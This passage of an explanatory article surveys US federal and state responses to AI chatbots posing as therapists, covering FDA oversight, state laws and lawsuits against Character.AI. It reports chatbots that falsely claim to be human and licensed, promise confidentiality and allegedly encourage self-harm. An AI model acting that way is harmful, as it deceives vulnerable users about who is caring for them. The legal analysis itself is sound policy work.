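A specific ban would have advantages over the general law on deception, because Congress could say that a notice is no defence and nobody would need to argue about what a reasonable user believes. But Prinstein's wording is about what a chatbot does, and a chatbot cannot be fined, so a workable law would have to say whether the company, the user who created the character, or both are responsible.

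Prinstein also pointed out that "psychologist" and "psychiatrist" are usually reserved for people with the right training and licence, but in most states anyone can call themselves a therapist. A ban on posing as a licensed professional might therefore miss a character called "Therapist", although many users would assume the title meant someone with a licence. The FTC's test is more flexible because it depends on what people understand the title to mean, regardless of state licensing law.

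He went too far in saying that chatbots "are programmed to tell young users that they are a 'therapist'". Users create many of these characters, and although the published tests show models making false claims, they don't show that anyone at the company instructed the models to make them. Under a law against deception, a company that wrote the false claims would be much easier to pursue than one that failed to prevent them.

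The APA also turned to the FDA, whose lack of oversight Evans had complained about in his letter. On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. In her slides for the meeting, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Wright (2025) explained why most chatbots escape the agency's review. A company that claims its chatbot can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder has to show the FDA that the chatbot is safe and effective. A company that says its chatbot is for stress, wellbeing or entertainment generally does not, even if many people use the chatbot for therapy.

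Wright wanted the rules to account for how people actually use these products. She also asked for a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to actively regulate. Users currently have no simple way to check a chatbot's claims.

Wright was not aware of any AI chatbot that the FDA had cleared, though she expected some soon. A year later, in November 2026, the FDA had still not authorised any mental health chatbot, according to the Government Accountability Office. The agency does regulate other psychological software, such as the programs Wright had described to the House for insomnia, ADHD and substance use disorders, which patients get through a licensed provider. So any chatbot's claim to have FDA approval to treat a mental illness would also have been false.

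The APA had brought these requests together in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* in November 2025. It told the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, though it thought they might be suitable alongside a human therapist. It asked federal policymakers to close the gaps in FDA oversight, perhaps through a new body or several agencies working together, and to pass a law against chatbots posing as licensed professionals.

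The advisory also called on developers to display prominent notices that the user is talking to an AI. This is compatible with Wright's earlier objection to Character.AI's notices, because a notice can help a user as long as the chatbot doesn't then deny being an AI.

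## What the states did: new laws and lawsuits

While the APA was asking federal bodies to act, states began passing laws, and at least ten had done so by the end of June 2026. Some ban companies from offering therapy without a human professional, and others ban them from presenting software as a professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots but sets conditions on them.

### Laws about who provides therapy

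The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. It exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy.

The Act also limits therapists' use of AI. They may use it for scheduling or notes, but may not let it communicate with clients in any therapeutic way. This seems to rule out even a chatbot like Therabot, whose messages clinicians reviewed. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for clinical research.

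Rhode Island and Vermont passed similar bans in June 2026 but allowed more uses of AI that someone has checked. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) exempts approved research and any tool that the FDA has cleared. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) also allows approved studies. It lets professionals use AI tools, including FDA-authorised products that they prescribe or recommend, if they review and approve the services. The FDA exceptions don't currently cover any mental health chatbot, since the agency has authorised none.

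Vermont is also less strict about which professionals qualify. Its list includes psychotherapists who have no licence but appear on a state roster. The Vermont law therefore mainly keeps a person in charge, while the Illinois law also reserves therapy for people with licences.

Rhode Island's health and human services office can investigate violations of the state's ban, but the Act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, not for offering AI therapy. Colorado and Maine also restricted AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

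### Laws about who can claim to be a therapist

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits a company from stating or implying that its AI system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or other mental health provider. The company also may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to say so. A separate rule bans AI that a company has specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it.

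Tennessee has a much shorter law. No one who develops or deploys an AI system may "advertise or represent to the public" that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional, according to LexBlog (2026). The original bill seems to have been broader. The Tennessee Department of Health describes it as a ban on deploying an AI system "that advertises or represents" itself in this way. The change matters for therapist characters because a chatbot's replies may mislead users even when the company's advertising is honest. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho passed its own restriction on such claims in the same week.

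Wright had asked for the rules on professional titles to apply to algorithms, and California's law comes closest to doing this. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes the state's existing rules on health care titles enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers titles in a system's "advertising or functionality" and also bans any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice.

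Utah was more permissive. Its law, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, including whenever a user asks. According to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025), companies may not sell users' personal information or use what people tell the chatbot to tailor advertisements within it. A company has a defence if it files a written policy with the state, follows it, and documents how it developed the chatbot, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

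| State and law | Enacted | What it restricts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | 1 August 2025 | Therapy without a licensed professional | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Vermont, H.816 | 17 June 2026 | Mental health services without a professional | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
| Rhode Island, S 2197 | 22 June 2026 | Therapy without a licensed professional | State health office investigates; no fine set for this ban |
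| Nevada, AB 406 | 5 June 2025 | Claims that AI is a provider, and AI specifically programmed to give care | State health division; up to $15,000 per violation |
| California, AB 489 | 11 October 2025 | AI that implies a health care licence | Licensing boards; each use is a separate violation |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | 1 April 2026 | Claims that AI is a qualified professional | Private lawsuits |
| Utah, HB 452 | 25 March 2025 | Undisclosed AI and misuse of users' data | Consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation |

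It's hard to say how much the APA's appeal influenced the states' actions. A legislator filed the Illinois bill on 27 January 2025, according to the timeline in Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight*. That was 17 days after the APA's letter became public, but before Evans spoke to the FTC panel. The letter could have influenced the bill, but the dates alone are poor evidence that it did.

Other groups also wanted these laws. In California, the state's medical association and SEIU California, a union, sponsored AB 489, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). When Rhode Island's legislature announced its new laws in *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), it mentioned the parents who had testified to Congress about their children's deaths, but not the APA.

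### Would these laws reach a "Psychologist" on Character.AI?

Suppose someone in distress asks a user-made "Psychologist" on an entertainment app for help and asks whether it is human. The chatbot, which is much like the "Therapist" considered under the FTC's test, says it is human and licensed, despite the usual notice that characters are not real.

In Illinois, the company would probably argue that it offers fiction, not therapy. The notice supports that defence but is not decisive, because the Act bans providing therapy as well as advertising it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and a regulator could argue that the conversation fits this definition despite the notice.

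The difficulty is deciding whose purpose counts. The user may want treatment while the company wants to entertain, and the person who made the character may have meant it as a joke. If the user's purpose were enough, the Act might also cover ChatGPT whenever someone asked it for help with anxiety. A court might well hesitate to go that far, but it would more readily apply the Act to a character that calls itself a psychologist and claims a licence.

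The company's chances might be better in the other two states. Rhode Island's definition omits the word "improve", so a character that only offers encouragement may fall outside it. Vermont defines mental health services as those that use both therapeutic communication and "therapeutic decisions", meaning final decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A character that only sympathises makes no such decision, though the one that gave Hengesbach and Winters' invented patient a schedule for reducing a dose arguably made one.

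Nevada's rule on claims fits the character better. It applies to any "avatar" of an AI system and covers any term people commonly use for a mental health provider, which surely includes "psychologist". It is unclear whether the company did "knowingly cause" the false reply. The notice helps the company, but published tests had already shown that its model made such claims. Nevada's ban on the service is less likely to apply, because naming a character does not amount to specifically programming a general-purpose model to give therapy.

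California's AB 489 does not require such knowledge, and a chatbot's replies are surely part of its functionality, so the law is the best fit for the false claim. It would probably also cover a character called "Therapist" that claimed to be a licensed human, even where that title has no legal protection. The company could still defend itself by citing its notice, or Section 230 for the character's name.

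It is not certain how boldly California will enforce the law. In *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the California Board of Psychology says that its investigations may involve chatbots and could end in cease-and-desist letters or citations. But one passage describes the ban as applying to people and entities "regulated by the Board", a limit that is not in the statute and would normally exclude an entertainment company.

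In Utah, the first dispute would be over whether the character is a "mental health chatbot." If it is, the false reply clearly violates the law, because the user asked whether it was AI and it did not disclose that it was.

None of the claim laws deals with Evans's other complaint, sycophancy, though the Illinois Act would cover a sycophantic chatbot if it offered therapy.

### California's vetoed bill

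SB 903, a bill by California state senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, would have stopped companion chatbots from advertising or providing psychotherapy, according to Vargas (2026) in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits*. Padilla said that AI could do administrative work and support clinicians but could not practise psychotherapy, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*.

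The bill also regulated how clinicians use AI, and these rules seem to have led to its veto. For instance, an AI could score a mental health questionnaire, but a professional had to interpret the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He thought the restrictions were too broad and objected to making professionals directly approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited further work on protecting professional judgement.

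Those reasons are about clinics, not entertainment apps, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom thinks therapist characters are acceptable. He also signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensed clinicians. The act also extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots. If a therapist character counted as a health care chatbot, its company would owe users some of the confidentiality that these characters have falsely promised.

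Earlier that month Newsom had signed SB 1119, a law on minors' use of companion chatbots. It requires independent child safety audits and lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Access, free speech and a patchwork of rules

The most serious objection to banning AI therapy is that many people cannot get any other kind. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could be denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment. For people without a therapist, it is fair to compare a chatbot with no therapy at all, and Therabot did well in roughly that comparison.

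Commercial therapy bots did badly in Moore and colleagues' tests, so defenders of the bans can argue that Therabot is not typical. That is a reason to test chatbots and approve the good ones, as Rhode Island's exception for FDA-cleared tools allows. The Illinois Act has no such exception. It may favour the wrong products, since a company that openly builds a therapy chatbot clearly breaks the law, while one whose general-purpose chatbot gives similar advice can say it never offered therapy.

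The bans may also protect therapists as well as patients. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department, IDFPR, listed protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers among the law's benefits. Protecting jobs is a poor reason to deny someone help, though the safety concerns may still be valid.

AB 489 met little resistance in California, perhaps partly because the access argument is a very weak objection to laws on false claims. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 489*, recorded no opposition.

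A company would struggle to defend a chatbot's false claim to be licensed on First Amendment grounds, because states can generally ban misleading commercial statements. A ban on AI therapy is easier to challenge because therapy is mostly talk. States have long required human therapists to hold licences, but their power to require the same of software may depend on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, which Garcia's case left unsettled.

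Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. The complaint is fair for therapy services, since a supervised chatbot might be legal in Vermont and illegal in Illinois. The rules on what chatbots may claim to be are easier to reconcile. A company can meet much of what these rules require by reliably stopping its chatbots from posing as licensed humans and having them disclose that they are AI when asked.

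Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposed federal law to override them, with an exception for child safety. Laws against AI therapy also protect adults, so it is unclear how far that exception would cover them.

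An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Tennessee, Idaho, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island passed their laws after Trump signed the order. The disagreement continued into the autumn. While Newsom was deciding on California's latest bills, AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse relying on companies to regulate themselves, as WilmerHale notes.

### Lawsuits and inquiries under older laws

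No fine or court ruling under the new therapy and title laws appears to have become public by early December 2026. The main known actions against chatbot companies rely on older laws, which several states began using before most of the new laws took effect.

In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misled people by marketing themselves as mental health tools. He sent both companies formal demands for information. His concerns included chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, invent qualifications and promise confidentiality. The investigation is very close to the one Evans had requested from the FTC, but it falls under Texas consumer protection law. It is still an inquiry, and Paxton does not appear to have announced any findings.

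Pennsylvania went further in 2026 and sued Character Technologies, accusing it of unlicensed medical practice. The suit puts Evans's comparison between chatbots and people before a court. A state suing under a licensing law does not normally have to prove that a patient was harmed, but it must persuade the court that a company practises medicine when its model plays a doctor. California avoided this problem in AB 489 by explicitly covering companies that develop or deploy AI.

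Kentucky's attorney general also sued the company, in January 2026, but false credentials do not seem central to that case. In October the state released previously redacted parts of the complaint. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, described chatbots that allegedly told users to starve or cut themselves, but did not mention any that posed as therapists. These allegations about what the model says to vulnerable people are serious, but they add little to the evidence on whether people mistake characters for clinicians.

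The bankruptcy of Character Technologies complicates these cases. The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets, as Harrison Dupré reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but governments enforcing their regulatory powers are an exception. Pennsylvania and Kentucky can therefore probably continue to seek court orders and a ruling on penalties. To collect any money, they would have to go through the bankruptcy court, where other creditors also have claims.

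The planned sale of the company's assets could matter more than the pause. A buyer might be able to buy the app free of many old legal claims, and an order against Character Technologies would not necessarily bind the new owner. The new state laws would still apply to whoever runs the app. If the buyer keeps the therapist characters, California's licensing boards could act against the buyer over any new claim to hold a licence, without waiting for the older lawsuits to end.
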